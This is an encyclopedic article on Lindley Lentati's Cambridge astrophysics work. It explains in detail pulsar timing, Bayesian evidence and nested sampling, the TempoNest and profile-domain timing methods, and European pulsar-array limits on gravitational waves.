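# Lindley Lentati: from pulsar timing to AI safety research

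## Lentati's years in Cambridge astrophysics and how pulsar timing works

Lindley Lentati is a British researcher who worked in the 2010s in the Astrophysics Group of the Cavendish Laboratory, the physics department of the University of Cambridge. They worked mostly on statistical methods for timing pulsars, rotating neutron stars whose radio beams reach Earth as regular pulses. They later became chief technical officer of Cambridge Inference Ltd and co-authored a 2025 paper on manipulation by misaligned AI, systems that pursue goals contrary to those of their developers or users.

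### Posts, co-authors and papers

The dates of Lentati's time at Cambridge come mostly from the addresses on papers. Lentati is listed first, with a Cavendish address, on *Variations in the Fundamental constants in the QSO Host J1148+5251*, a November 2012 study of distant galaxies written with Alexander and colleagues. The same address appears on *TempoNest* (2013), by Lentati, Alexander and colleagues, which introduced a program for analysing pulsar data, and on a galaxy survey from December 2014. Lentati held a Junior Research Fellowship at Trinity Hall, a Cambridge college, in the mid-2010s. The papers and publication indexes do not give a thesis title, a supervisor or a date of appointment.

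Lentati wrote repeatedly with three Cavendish colleagues. Paul Alexander was a co-author from the 2012 paper onwards. Michael Hobson and Farhan Feroz had already written MultiNest, a general statistical program that much of Lentati's work depends on, and both co-wrote the TempoNest paper. A 2017 cosmology paper still listed Hobson and Alexander at the same address as Lentati.

Counts of Lentati's papers vary by source. Rankless' *L. Lentati*, a profile built from the open bibliographic database OpenAlex, shows 22 papers with 570 citations, while another copy of the profile shows 27 papers and about 1,000 citations. Much of the gap is probably galaxy research, which accounts for 11 papers in the longer version but is not among the top three topics in the shorter one, where the third topic has eight papers. *Publication data of Lentati, Lindley*, a page at the Japanese physics institute IPMU,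 lists 19 titles. Eleven concern pulsars, five concern distant galaxies, two concern hydrogen in the early universe, and one concerns X-ray sources in the galaxy NGC 4278. That list is also incomplete, since it lacks two gas surveys from 2014. These sources support only an approximate total in the twenties.

Lentati was still publishing in astrophysics in 2019, as a co-author of the second data release of the International Pulsar Timing Array, according to REAL, the repository of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. They also gave lectures, which Miles and Reardon (2023) credit as one of three main influences in *How I stopped worrying and learnt to love Bayesian Statistics*, a set of slides for a pulsar workshop.

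### From pulses to timing residuals

A single pulse is usually too faint to detect, and its shape changes from one rotation to the next. Observers therefore cut the recorded signal into pieces one rotation long and average them. A pulsar that rotates once every 5 milliseconds completes 720,000 rotations in an hour, and the average of that many pulses has a very stable shape, called the pulse profile.

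Software then compares the profile with a template, a clean version of the same shape from earlier observations. In its simplest form the comparison treats the profile as

$$p(t) = a + b\,s(t-\tau) + n(t),$$

where $s$ is the template, $a$ a constant background level, $b$ the brightness of the pulse, $n$ the noise and $\tau$ the shift that lines the two shapes up. Adding $\tau$ to the clock time of the observation gives the time of arrival, the measured moment at which the averaged pulse reached the telescope. Its uncertainty is roughly the width of the pulse divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, so a pulse 100 microseconds wide with a ratio of 100 yields a time of arrival good to about a microsecond.

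Because the telescope moves with the Earth around the Sun, the pulses of one pulsar can arrive up to about 500 seconds early or late over a year, which is the time light takes to travel from the Sun to the Earth. The software corrects for this by converting each arrival time to the time when the pulse would have reached the solar system's centre of mass.

What remains should follow the timing model, the formula that predicts arrival times. At its core is a count of rotations,

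$$N(t) = N_0 + \nu(t-t_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\dot\nu(t-t_0)^2,$$

with $\nu$ the spin frequency and $\dot\nu$ the rate at which the spin slows. Every pulse should arrive when $N$ is a whole number. Around this core the model needs terms for the pulsar's position on the sky, for any companion star and for the gas between the stars, as Vigeland and Vallisneri (2013), in *Bayesian inference for pulsar timing models*, set out. The timing residual is the measured time of arrival minus the predicted one.

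Each kind of error in the model produces a different pattern in the residuals. If the spin frequency is slightly wrong, the residuals drift along a straight line, and if the slowing rate is wrong, they follow a parabola. A position error of one arcsecond produces a wave with a period of one year and an amplitude of up to 2.4 milliseconds. The standard program, Tempo2, starts from a guess, computes the residuals, and adjusts the parameters by least squares until the values settle. Shaifullah (2025), in *Pulsar timing arrays*, reviews techniques that keep timing precise to less than a microsecond over a decade, during which a 5-millisecond pulsar turns about 63 billion times.

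### Noise that looks like a signal

At this precision, astronomers can look for gravitational waves. A wave that crosses the path between a pulsar and the Earth makes pulses arrive slightly early or late. Stephen Taylor, a frequent co-author of Lentati's, describes searches for waves with periods of months to decades in *The Dawn of Gravitational Wave Astronomy at Light-year Wavelengths* (2025). These searches use a pulsar timing array, a set of very stable pulsars that observers time together.

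Slow gravitational waves are hard to detect because the data also contain other slow variations. Some of the error is white noise, which is independent from one observation to the next and averages out. But neutron stars also rotate a little irregularly, and the irregularities add up to red noise, a slow, correlated wandering of the residuals that is strongest at low frequencies. Theorists expect gravitational waves to have a similar effect. For the combined waves from many pairs of giant black holes, they usually predict that the power in the residuals is proportional to frequency to the power $-13/3$, so halving the frequency multiplies the power by about twenty. A pulsar's own spin noise can have an equally steep spectrum. Data from one pulsar can't distinguish the two, so the search has to rely on patterns that several pulsars share.

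Fitting the timing model can also hide slow variations in the residuals. Suppose the residuals vary with a period of 20 years and the observations cover 10. Over those 10 years the variation looks much like a parabola, so a least-squares fit will remove most of it by changing the slowing rate $\dot\nu$. The fitted slowing rate is then wrong, and the residuals look flatter than they should. Tempo2 treats each time of arrival as the timing model plus white noise. Lentati and colleagues pointed out that real data rarely fit this description and that the timing model absorbs part of the power of any red process, including gravitational waves.

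The gas between the stars causes a similar confusion. Free electrons delay radio waves, and the delay grows with the dispersion measure, the column of electrons between pulsar and Earth:

$$\Delta t \approx 4.15\ \text{ms} \times \mathrm{DM} \times \left(\frac{f}{1\ \text{GHz}}\right)^{-2},$$

with DM in the customary unit of parsecs per cubic centimetre and $f$ the radio frequency. The pulsar, the Earth and the gas all move, so the column changes over months and years. A change of only 0.001 units delays pulses by 2.1 microseconds at 1.4 GHz, which is already more than the precision that the best pulsars allow. At 3 GHz the same change costs less than half a microsecond. A gravitational wave, by contrast, delays all radio frequencies equally. Observers who record at two well-separated frequencies can therefore solve for the dispersion measure and subtract its effect, but older data often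 come from a single band, and there a drifting column of electrons is just one more slow wander.

### Choosing between models

An analyst thus has several explanations for the same residuals and needs a rule for deciding how many of them the data justify. Lentati's papers take the rule from Bayes' theorem. For a model with parameters $\Theta$,

$$P(\Theta) = \frac{L(\Theta)\,\pi(\Theta)}{Z}.$$

The prior, $\pi(\Theta)$, states how plausible each parameter value was before the observations. The likelihood, $L(\Theta)$, is the probability of the data if those values are right. Their product, suitably scaled, is the posterior, $P(\Theta)$, the plausibility of each value afterwards. The scaling factor $Z$ is the Bayesian evidence, the probability of the data under the whole model, averaged over its parameters:

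$$Z = \int L(\Theta)\,\pi(\Theta)\,d\Theta.$$

Analysts can ignore the evidence, $Z$, if they only want parameter values, but they need it to compare two models. The odds between the models are the ratio of their evidences multiplied by their prior odds. Analysts often set the prior odds to one, as in *The UTMOST pulsar timing programme II* (2020), which used Lentati's software to compare descriptions of timing noise across many pulsars.

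In an invented example, a telescope gets a new receiver, and afterwards the pulses of one pulsar arrive 2 microseconds late on average, with an uncertainty of 1 microsecond. Under model A, the receiver changed nothing. Model B allows a shift of unknown size, anywhere from $-10$ to $+10$ microseconds with equal prior probability. If a perfect fit has a likelihood of 1, model A's evidence is $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, because it misses by two standard deviations. Model B can fit perfectly, but only over a small part of its 20-microsecond range, so its average likelihood is $\sqrt{2\pi}/20 \approx 0.125$. The odds are close to even, with A slightly ahead, although B's best fit has more than seven times the likelihood of A's. If the delay had been 3 microseconds, the odds would have been 11 to 1 for B.

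The evidence therefore includes a penalty for the extra parameter, which nobody had to set by hand. The size of the penalty depends on the prior. If model B had allowed shifts of up to 100 microseconds either way, its evidence would have been ten times smaller, and its lead in the 3-microsecond case would have almost disappeared. This dependence is the usual objection to the Bayesian evidence, and it is a fair one, because an arbitrary prior range makes part of the answer arbitrary. Large differences in evidence hold for any reasonable range, but small ones may depend on which range is chosen.

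With one parameter the average is easy to compute. With dozens it is a hard numerical problem, and for this Lentati and the Cavendish colleagues used nested sampling, an algorithm of John Skilling's from 2004 that computes the evidence and samples the probable parameter values along the way. It turns the many-dimensional integral into a one-dimensional one. Let $X$ be the fraction of the prior in which the likelihood exceeds some level. As the level rises, $X$ shrinks from 1 towards 0, and

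$$Z = \int_0^1 L(X)\,dX.$$

The algorithm scatters a set of, say, 100 "live" points over the prior. It finds the point with the lowest likelihood, records it, and replaces it with a new random point that has a higher likelihood. Each replacement shrinks the surviving region by about 1%. For model B above, the live points initially range from $-10$ to $+10$ microseconds, and after about 230 replacements they occupy a tenth of that range, roughly from 1 to 3 microseconds. The evidence is the sum of the recorded likelihoods, each multiplied by the slice of $X$ that its point represents.

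Finding a better point takes the most computation, because late in the run almost all of the prior is worse. MultiNest draws ellipsoids around the live points and searches only inside them, which also works when the good values lie in several separate regions. Even this becomes slow in many dimensions, since most of an ellipsoid's volume is near its surface, where proposals tend to fail. A faster mode holds the success rate constant but gives unreliable evidence values. A later refinement, importance nested sampling, also uses the rejected points, and Lentati and colleagues judged its evidence values reliable in problems of around 50 dimensions. They needed this because a timing model with more than 20 parameters, combined with a description of the noise, can reach 50 or 60 dimensions.

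### Galaxies and early hydrogen

Lentati had compared models in this way before TempoNest existed. In a 2012 paper, Lentati and colleagues tested whether constants of nature had changed since the early universe. They compared two spectral lines from the same galaxy, one from carbon monoxide and one from ionised carbon. The lines would have slightly different redshifts if the square of the fine structure constant divided by the proton-to-electron mass ratio had changed. In the galaxy around the quasar J1148+5251, the redshifts differed by 4.5 standard deviations in the simplest fit. But gases in different parts of a galaxy also move differently, which can produce the same difference in redshift. Gases in the same place should produce lines of the same shape, so the team compared a model with one common shape against a model with two.

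For J1148+5251, the natural log of the evidence was 1.15 higher for the common shape, giving odds of $e^{1.15} \approx 3.2$ to 1, or a probability of 76%. Separate shapes were favoured in two other galaxies, with probabilities of 62% and above 99.99%. The team concluded that the gases were in different places and that the offsets provided little information about the constants. That reasoning is weakest for J1148+5251, where the shapes agreed, though its carbon monoxide line was also the noisiest in the set.

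*A Bayesian blind survey for cold molecular gas in the Universe* (2014) searched radio data of the Hubble Deep Field North for galaxies without a target list, using the Bayesian evidence to compute the probability that each candidate was real. Follow-up observations confirmed the strongest. *COLDz* (Lentati, Wagg and colleagues, 2014) reported a gas-rich galaxy at redshift 2.48 that has no counterpart in visible light and that conventional searches for ordinary star-forming galaxies would have missed. *Bayesian power spectrum estimation at the Epoch of Reionization* (Sims, Lentati and colleagues, 2017) developed a way to measure the faint radio signal of hydrogen from the era when the first stars and galaxies ionised the gas around them. The method has about 20,000 parameters, far too many for nested sampling, so the team chose Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the probability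 surface to move through it. A smooth foreground with $10^8$ times the power of the signal had no detectable effect on the result.

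## TempoNest and the analysis of whole pulse shapes

### Describing slow noise with a few frequencies

Around 2012, a Bayesian analysis of a pulsar timing array could take hours on a supercomputer, mostly because the program had to invert a covariance matrix every time it tried new parameter values. This matrix records how strongly each residual is related to every other, and the likelihood needs it because red noise makes neighbouring residuals resemble each other. The work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of observations. One practice data set had 36 pulsars with 130 observations each, so its matrix had 4,680 rows and columns, and a single inversion took on the order of $10^{11}$ operations.

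Lentati, Alexander and colleagues (2012), in *A hyper-efficient model-independent bayesian method for the analysis of pulsar timing data*, which *Physical Review D* published in 2013, found a way to shrink the matrix. They wrote the slow part of the residuals as a sum of waves,

$$s(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[a_k \sin\frac{2\pi k t}{T} + b_k\cos\frac{2\pi k t}{T}\right],$$

where $T$ is the length of the observations. A few waves are enough because the power of red noise falls so steeply. If it is proportional to frequency to the power $-13/3$, the ninth wave has about 1/14,000 of the power of the first, and higher ones soon disappear under the white noise. For the simplest practice data, nine frequencies sufficed. That meant 648 wave amplitudes in place of 4,680 residuals, which makes the inversion nearly 400 times cheaper.

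The analyst can either fit the power at each frequency separately, without assuming a shape for the spectrum, or require the powers to follow a two-parameter power law. On a 16-core machine, the power-law version took at most four minutes, while an established method took between 130 and 235. But Rutger van Haasteren, a co-author of the paper, had meanwhile developed a faster method that compresses the data. The power-law version was no faster than this method, taking 47 seconds for a thousand evaluations of the likelihood, compared with 45 for the compression method.

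The version with free powers is slower, and the best sampler for it depends on the number of frequencies. MultiNest took 10 minutes for 9 frequencies and 180 minutes for 17. The team also tried the Guided Hamiltonian Sampler, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that sets step sizes automatically. It sampled all the wave amplitudes directly, a total of 1,277 parameters for 17 frequencies, and took 35 minutes for 9 frequencies and 110 minutes for 17. The two methods were about equally fast at 15 frequencies.

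All versions recovered the artificial signals about as well as the established method. In the data set with the weakest signal, the free versions gave an amplitude of $0.32 \pm 0.09$ (in units of $10^{-14}$), two standard deviations below the true value of 0.5. They also could not measure any power at one cycle per year, because the fit for a pulsar's position absorbs any wave with that period.

### How TempoNest works

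The 2012 method used a linearised timing model, which assumes that predicted arrival times change in proportion to changes in the parameters. TempoNest, a program described in a 2013 preprint that appeared in a journal in 2014, could avoid this approximation. It uses MultiNest to select sets of parameter values to try and Tempo2 to compute the predicted arrival times for each set.

The user supplies a file of arrival times with their uncertainties, a file with a first guess at the timing model, and a prior range for each parameter. In one test, Lentati and colleagues ran Tempo2 ten times, until its fit settled, then let each timing parameter vary by up to ten of Tempo2's standard errors in either direction.

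TempoNest then corrects the quoted uncertainties. An uncertainty $\sigma$ becomes

$$\hat\sigma^2 = (\alpha\sigma)^2 + \beta^2.$$

The factor $\alpha$, which pulsar astronomers call EFAC, corrects for quoted errors that are too small or too large by the same proportion. The term $\beta$, called EQUAD, accounts for scatter unrelated to the quoted error, such as the slight variation in the average of a finite number of pulses. With a quoted error of 100 nanoseconds, $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 50$ nanoseconds, the corrected error is $\sqrt{120^2 + 50^2} = 130$ nanoseconds. Each observing system can have its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

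For red noise, the user can again choose free powers or a power law,

$$S(f) = A^2\left(\frac{f}{1\ \text{yr}^{-1}}\right)^{-\gamma},$$

where $A$ sets the strength at one cycle per year and $\gamma$ the steepness. Changes in the dispersion measure get their own set of waves, multiplied by the inverse square of the radio frequency, and their own power law. If $t_i$ is a measured arrival time, $\tau_i$ the time that the timing model predicts and $s_i$ the sum of all the slow waves at that moment, the likelihood is

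$$L \propto \prod_i \frac{1}{\hat\sigma_i}\exp\left[-\frac{(t_i-\tau_i-s_i)^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2}\right].$$

The factor $1/\hat\sigma_i$ keeps the fit from treating everything as white noise. Larger errors reduce the penalty for a misfit, but they also lower the likelihood of every point through this factor. TempoNest gives the wave amplitudes a Gaussian prior, whose width comes from the spectrum, and integrates over them with an exact formula. MultiNest then has to explore only the timing parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the numbers that describe the spectra. The output is the Bayesian evidence for the model and a set of samples from the posterior, which give the user parameter values and uncertainties.

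### When the linear approximation fails

To find out how much the linear approximation matters, the team simulated 216 arrival times from PSR J1713+0747, a pulsar that orbits a companion star every 68 days. They used three levels of noise and fitted each data set with both the linear and the full timing model. With 100 nanoseconds of white noise, the two models gave practically identical results. With 1 microsecond, the linear model underestimated the uncertainty in the companion's mass by a factor of 2.4. With 100 nanoseconds of white noise plus strong red noise, it underestimated that uncertainty by a factor of 10.8 and the uncertainty in the size of the orbit by a factor of 8.8.

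This is because several orbital parameters can compensate for each other. A heavier companion in a more tilted orbit can produce nearly the same arrival times as a lighter one seen edge-on, and the combinations that fit lie along a curve. A linear model replaces the curve with a straight line, which diverges from it away from the best fit. In good data, the plausible values cover such a short piece of the curve that the difference between the line and the curve doesn't matter.

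As a check, the team generated 10,591 versions of the 1-microsecond data and fitted them with Tempo2. If Tempo2's uncertainties were right, about ten estimates of orbital parameters across all the fits should have missed the true value by more than four standard errors. Estimates of four of the parameters missed by that much far more often than expected.

The factor of ten is an extreme case, though. In the simulation with red noise, the full model gave a companion mass of $2 \pm 3$ solar masses, although the true value was 0.31. The data hardly constrained the mass, so the size of the uncertainty depends partly on the range the prior allowed. Pulsars without a companion showed no such effect.

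### The noise of PSR B1937+21

PSR B1937+21 has no companion, but its residuals wander strongly. The team used 420 public arrival times, recorded over eight years at two radio frequencies, to compare models of its noise. The table shows the natural log of each model's evidence relative to the first model.

| Red noise | Dispersion measure | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free powers, consecutive frequencies | Free powers, consecutive frequencies | 0 |
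| Free powers, selected frequencies | Free powers, selected frequencies | 4.3 |
| Power law | Free powers | 0.7 |
| Free powers | Power law | 11.5 |
| Power law | Power law | 11.9 |
| Power law | Two power laws | 11.5 |

Lentati and colleagues concluded that simple power laws describe both kinds of noise best. The support is strong for the dispersion measure, where the power law raised the log evidence by more than 11. With that already in the model, a power law for the red noise added only 0.4, which is weak support, equivalent to odds of 1.5 to 1.

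The estimated steepness of the red noise, $\gamma$, also depended on the dispersion model. With dispersion corrections from an earlier study, $\gamma$ was $3.9 \pm 0.6$. When TempoNest fitted the dispersion measure itself, $\gamma$ was $5.3 \pm 0.9$. The team suspected that the older corrections had left some fast variations in the data and that these made the spectrum look flatter. The two values agree within their uncertainties, but interpreting $\gamma$ physically requires knowing which dispersion model was used.

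The choice of noise model had a much larger effect on the timing parameters. TempoNest's values differed from those of a standard Tempo2 fit by about 30 of Tempo2's standard errors on average, and its uncertainties for the spin parameters were more than a hundred times larger. Using Tempo2's errors to set the priors is therefore risky, since a range of ten standard errors, as in the earlier test, would have excluded most of the right answers here. An existing Tempo2 add-on that allows for red noise gave values consistent with TempoNest's, but with uncertainties two to three times larger. The team could reproduce most of that difference by leaving out the white-noise corrections and fixing $\gamma$, as the add-on does. They cautioned that most millisecond pulsars will not show differences as large as those in PSR B1937+21, and that the size of the differences is hard to predict.

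TempoNest was still in use in 2020, when *The UTMOST pulsar timing programme II* used it with MultiNest as the sampler. By 2023, the large pulsar timing arrays mostly used a newer Python package, ENTERPRISE, for their gravitational-wave searches. ENTERPRISE describes red noise with the same kind of Fourier series as TempoNest.

### Fitting the pulse shape directly

TempoNest starts from times of arrival, so any error in them affects its results. Those times come from matching each pulse profile to a template, which assumes that the profile's shape never changes. If a small bump grows on one side of the pulse, the match shifts, and the pulse appears to arrive early or late. Once the software has reduced the profile to one number and an error bar, nobody can tell such a shift from a real delay.

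*Generative pulsar timing analysis* (Lentati, Alexander and Hobson, 2014) therefore skipped this step. Its method, profile-domain timing, uses the timing model to predict when each pulse should arrive, places a model profile at that time, and compares it with the recorded profile point by point. It fits the timing model, the noise and the pulse shape together.

The model profile is a sum of shapelets, bell curves multiplied by polynomials:

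$$s(t) = A\sum_{n}\zeta_n B_n(t-\tau;\Lambda), \qquad B_n(t;\Lambda) \propto H_n\!\left(\frac{t}{\Lambda}\right)e^{-t^2/2\Lambda^2}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the predicted arrival time, $\Lambda$ the width, $H_n$ the Hermite polynomial of order $n$, and $\zeta_n$ the weight of each shapelet. The first shapelet is a bell curve and the later ones add finer detail, so enough of them can reproduce any pulse. Astronomers more often build templates from several bell curves, but each needs its own width and position, and two of them can swap places without changing the fit, which makes the fit harder to sample. Shapelets share one width, and because their weights enter the formula linearly, the program can integrate over many of the amplitudes exactly, as TempoNest does with its waves.

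The first tests used simulated data for PSR J0030+0451. When the pulse shape was constant, the new method and TempoNest gave the same values and uncertainties, with or without red noise, as expected when the usual assumptions are true. In a third simulation, the pulse shape differed by about one part in 100,000 between two radio frequencies. The log evidence was 23 higher for a model with two shapes, so the method could detect the difference. The timing parameters stayed the same, however, so the paper had not yet shown that the method improved the timing.

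The calculation also needs no large dense matrices, and the team judged that an ordinary workstation could handle existing data sets. Fitting every individual pulse would have been even better, but the volume of data made that impossible.

### Pulses that change shape

The advantage appeared when the pulse shape varied over time. In *Profile Stochasticity in PSR J1909-3744* (2015), Lentati and Ryan Shannon added two kinds of variation to the model: jitter, a random shift of the whole pulse from one observation to the next, and random changes in its shape. Shannon worked at CSIRO, the Australian research agency that runs the Parkes radio telescope.

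In one simulation, Lentati and Shannon added a bump 1% as high as the pulse that drifted across the profile over 4,000 days. The bump looked like red noise in the times of arrival and raised the upper limit on a signal with the spectrum of gravitational waves from $1\times10^{-16}$ to $1\times10^{-15}$. Profile-domain timing that modelled random changes of shape halved the raised limit to $5\times10^{-16}$. They chose a steady drift because a model of random variation describes it poorly. The simulated data were ten times less noisy than the real data.

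They then analysed almost 11 years of real data from PSR J1909−3744. A standard analysis had found extra white noise in the observations from the oldest recording system. The cause was a sawtooth pattern, visible in about 10% of that system's profiles. Adding jitter to a model without extra noise raised the log evidence by 154. Adding fine-scale shape noise as well raised it by another 1,149 and left no sign of jitter. Times of arrival alone cannot distinguish jitter from shape noise. Both methods still gave a gravitational-wave limit of $1\times10^{-15}$, because the faulty system contributed little to it.

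The same data show why the parameters have to be fitted at the same time. When Lentati and Shannon fixed the timing model and the average profile at their best values, the limits on slow changes in shape became up to 1.8 times too strict.

These models had up to about 100 parameters, too many for MultiNest to handle well, so Lentati and Shannon used PolyChord, a newer nested sampling program that Hobson had helped to write. While MultiNest draws ellipsoids around the good region, PolyChord starts from a point inside it and moves along a series of random lines, looking on each line for a new point that is still good enough.

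### Wide radio bands

Newer receivers record a wide range of radio frequencies at once, and the shape of a pulse changes across that range. In *Wide-band Profile Domain Pulsar Timing Analysis* (2016), Lentati, Kerr and colleagues let the weight of each shapelet vary smoothly with frequency. They applied the method to three pulsars that the Parkes telescope had observed at frequencies between 700 and 3,600 megahertz for seven to nine years.

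Each data set now contained between 13,000 and 20,000 profiles, compared with about 300 in the study with Shannon. Computing the shapelets again for each profile would have taken far too long, so the team computed them once on a grid with steps of 1 nanosecond and looked up the nearest values. This made the likelihood about 100 times faster to evaluate. In a test on one profile, steps of 32 nanoseconds gave almost the same result, while steps of 128 nanoseconds visibly distorted it.

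The full model had more than 1,000 parameters. PolyChord can handle only about 200, so the team returned to the Guided Hamiltonian Sampler. That sampler estimates parameter values but does not calculate the Bayesian evidence, so the team could compare models only on the highest of the three frequency bands, where PolyChord still worked.

The timing parameters were on average 25% more precise than in an analysis of times of arrival from the same data. For a quantity such as the pulsar's distance, whose precision improves with the square root of the observing time, this is equivalent to about four more years of observations. Part of the further gain came from assuming that the dispersion measure changes smoothly, instead of fitting a separate value for every 30 days, as is usual. The smooth model made the orbital parameters 20% more precise for PSR J1713+0747, which has a 68-day orbit. The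 improvement was only 3% for PSR J1909−3744, which completes an orbit in a day and a half, because changes over 30 days are too slow to be confused with the effects of its orbit. The smooth model's advantage shrinks if the dispersion measure jumps.

The more precise measurements did not always agree with those from other methods. At the highest frequencies, the team measured a parallax of $0.71 \pm 0.05$ milliarcseconds for PSR J1713+0747, while radio imaging had given $0.95 \pm 0.06$. They attributed the difference, about three standard deviations, to chance.

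In the same pulsar, Lentati and colleagues found pulse shape changes of about 1%, which shifted the arrival times by up to 35 nanoseconds. They attributed the changes to the pulsar, partly because they were the same across the band, but acknowledged that they could not rule out an equipment fault with data from a single telescope. The shift was smaller than the 58-nanosecond uncertainty of the affected observation. Such shifts will matter more as telescopes improve, because a gravitational-wave background at the upper limit known at the time would change arrival times by only about 100 nanoseconds.

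### Scattering and a disturbed pulsar

Gas between the stars delays pulses and scatters them. Some of the radio waves take a longer path, which gives the pulse a tail that is much longer at low frequencies. A template without the tail gives a time of arrival that is too late. *Robust Estimation of Scattering in Pulsar Timing Analysis* (2017) extended the profile model to include scattering. Scattering smears the original pulse with a decaying curve. A Fourier transform, which breaks the pulse into its component frequencies, turns this smearing into a simple multiplication. Shapelets suit this method well because the Fourier transform of a shapelet is another shapelet.

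A wider team had already used profile-domain timing on a pulsar whose pulse shape changed. *The disturbance of a millisecond pulsar magnetosphere* (2016) concerns PSR J1643−1224, whose pulses began to arrive at unexpected times. The team had to decide whether the rotation had become irregular or whether the magnetosphere, the magnetised plasma around the star that produces the radio beam, had changed the shape of the pulse. They compared models with permanent and temporary changes of shape, with steady red noise, and with a passing irregularity in the timing alone. The data strongly disfavoured the last. The team also fitted the width of the new feature in the pulse and the time it took to fade in each of two radio bands. According to Lentati and colleagues, modelling the shape and the timing together made this pulsar's data about ten times more sensitive to gravitational waves.

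## Gravitational-wave limits from the European and international pulsar arrays

Lentati led two papers that applied these noise models to whole pulsar timing arrays. The 2015 paper used European data to set an upper limit on gravitational waves, and the 2016 paper examined the noise in the combined data of three arrays.

### A background from pairs of black holes

When two galaxies merge, the supermassive black holes at their centres sink to the middle of the new galaxy and can end up orbiting each other. Pairs of $10^8$ to $10^{10}$ solar masses emit gravitational waves with periods of years to decades.

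These pairs spiral inwards so slowly that a great many emit at almost the same frequency. Mingarelli, Casey-Clyde and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate how many in *Pulsar timing arrays: the emerging gravitational-wave landscape*. Ten years of observations can separate frequencies about 3 nanohertz apart. Near 10 nanohertz, a typical heavy pair takes some 35,000 years to drift across an interval of that width. If each of $10^{11}$ galaxies has merged once in the $10^{10}$ years since the universe began, the interval now contains about $10^{11} \times 35{,}000/10^{10} = 350{,}000$ pairs. Their waves add up to a random background, from which only pairs with unusually strong waves might stand out.

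The strain of a gravitational wave is the fraction by which it stretches and squeezes distances. For black hole pairs that lose energy only through gravitational waves, theorists expect the background to have a strain of

$$h_c(f) = A\left(\frac{f}{1\ \text{yr}^{-1}}\right)^{-2/3}.$$

Astronomers report their results as $A$, the strain amplitude at one cycle per year. The slope of the strain spectrum produces the $-13/3$ power law in the timing residuals.

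The background should therefore give every pulsar red noise with the same spectrum. That alone would not prove much, because the pulsars might simply have similar spin noise. Better proof comes from comparing pulsars in pairs. A gravitational wave affects arrival times both where it passes the pulsar and where it passes the Earth. The effects at the pulsars are unrelated, since the pulsars are thousands of light years apart. The effect at the Earth is common to all of them, but its size and sign depend on each pulsar's direction. Hellings and Downs worked out the resulting correlation in 1983. For two pulsars separated by an angle $\zeta$ on the sky, it is

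$$\Gamma(\zeta) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{x}{4} + \frac{3}{2}\,x\ln x, \qquad x = \frac{1-\cos\zeta}{2}.$$

This Hellings–Downs curve starts at 0.5 for pulsars close together in the sky, which share only the half of the effect that occurs at the Earth. It crosses zero near 50 degrees of separation, reaches a minimum of about $-0.15$ slightly above 80 degrees, and rises to 0.25 for pulsars on opposite sides of the sky.

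Two kinds of error also produce correlated residuals, but with different patterns. A faulty time standard shifts the measured arrival times of pulses from all pulsars equally. An error in a planet's mass misplaces the solar system's centre of mass, which makes pulses from one side of the sky appear early and those from the other side late.

### The European limit of 2015

The European Pulsar Timing Array had data on 42 pulsars from large telescopes in Germany, Britain, France and the Netherlands. In *European Pulsar Timing Array Limits On An Isotropic Stochastic Gravitational-Wave Background*, Lentati, Taylor and colleagues (2015) used six of these pulsars, with observations spanning almost 18 years. The six supplied 90% of the array's total signal-to-noise ratio, and the next best pulsar would have added only about 2%.

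Using only six pulsars kept the model manageable for MultiNest, but their noise still required 142 parameters, mostly white-noise corrections for the many combinations of telescope, receiver and recorder. The team fixed these corrections at values from earlier TempoNest fits and added one overall factor per pulsar, which left 30 parameters. Fits to individual pulsars gave consistent results with the full and reduced parameter sets.

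The analysis modelled each pulsar with its own power laws for red noise and for changes in the dispersion measure, and added a gravitational-wave background with the Hellings–Downs correlation between pulsars. The fullest model also allowed for a clock error, an error in the solar system model, and red noise that was similar in all pulsars but uncorrelated between them.

The result was $A < 3.0\times10^{-15}$ with 95% probability, and the three extra signals did not change it. This was half the limit of $6\times10^{-15}$ that van Haasteren, Levin and colleagues (2011) had obtained with a similar method in *Placing limits on the stochastic gravitational-wave background using European Pulsar Timing Array*. The Parkes array had published a lower limit, $2.4\times10^{-15}$, in 2013, but its method was so different that the two are hard to compare.

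When Lentati and colleagues fixed each pulsar's red noise at the best values from an earlier fit to that pulsar alone, the limit fell to $1.7\times10^{-15}$, but they called this figure erroneous. A fit to one pulsar includes any gravitational-wave signal in the pulsar's own noise, so fixing that noise in the joint analysis leaves little signal to attribute to a background. The team therefore fitted the pulsars' noise and the background at the same time.

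The limit also depends on the assumed slope. With the slope left free, it rose to $1.3\times10^{-14}$. The data were most sensitive to waves with periods of about six years, so a value at one cycle per year is an extrapolation. To see what set the limit, the team simulated the same observations without gravitational waves, again leaving the slope free. With only white noise, the limit was $4.3\times10^{-15}$. Adding slow spin noise raised it to $7.2\times10^{-15}$, and adding slow changes in the dispersion measure raised it to $1.2\times10^{-14}$, almost three times the white-noise limit and close to the real result.

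The team could not tell from the data whether the noise was correlated between pulsars. Six pulsars form only 15 pairs, and when the team fitted the correlations directly, almost any value between $-1$ and $1$ was possible. The Bayesian evidence did not clearly favour either correlated or uncorrelated noise.

The limit ruled out only about 5% of the range that one large set of models predicted for black holes. Lentati and colleagues added that surrounding stars and gas might speed up the black holes' inward spiral and weaken the background at the lowest frequencies, in which case the extrapolation would fail.

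The limit on cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe, was more competitive. When strings cross, they form loops, which oscillate and lose their energy mainly as gravitational waves. The team found that the string tension, in the dimensionless form $G\mu/c^2$, must be below $1.3\times10^{-7}$. This equalled the best limit from the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. The team acknowledged that the microwave limit is more dependable because it does not require assumptions about the loops. If all loops form at one large size, the pulsar limit drops to $3.0\times10^{-11}$.

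The team also searched for waves left over from inflation, the rapid expansion thought to have occurred in the universe's first instant. The new limit on their energy was nine times stricter than the previous one from pulsars, but still more than a million times higher than the simplest models predict.

### Telling a pulsar's noise from a telescope's

The 2015 analysis treated any red noise found in only one pulsar as that pulsar's spin noise. But a faulty receiver can also produce slowly varying timing errors. Lentati, Shannon and colleagues (2016), in *From Spin Noise to Systematics*, looked for such errors in the first data release of the International Pulsar Timing Array, which combined observations of 49 pulsars from the European array, the Parkes array and NANOGrav, the North American array.

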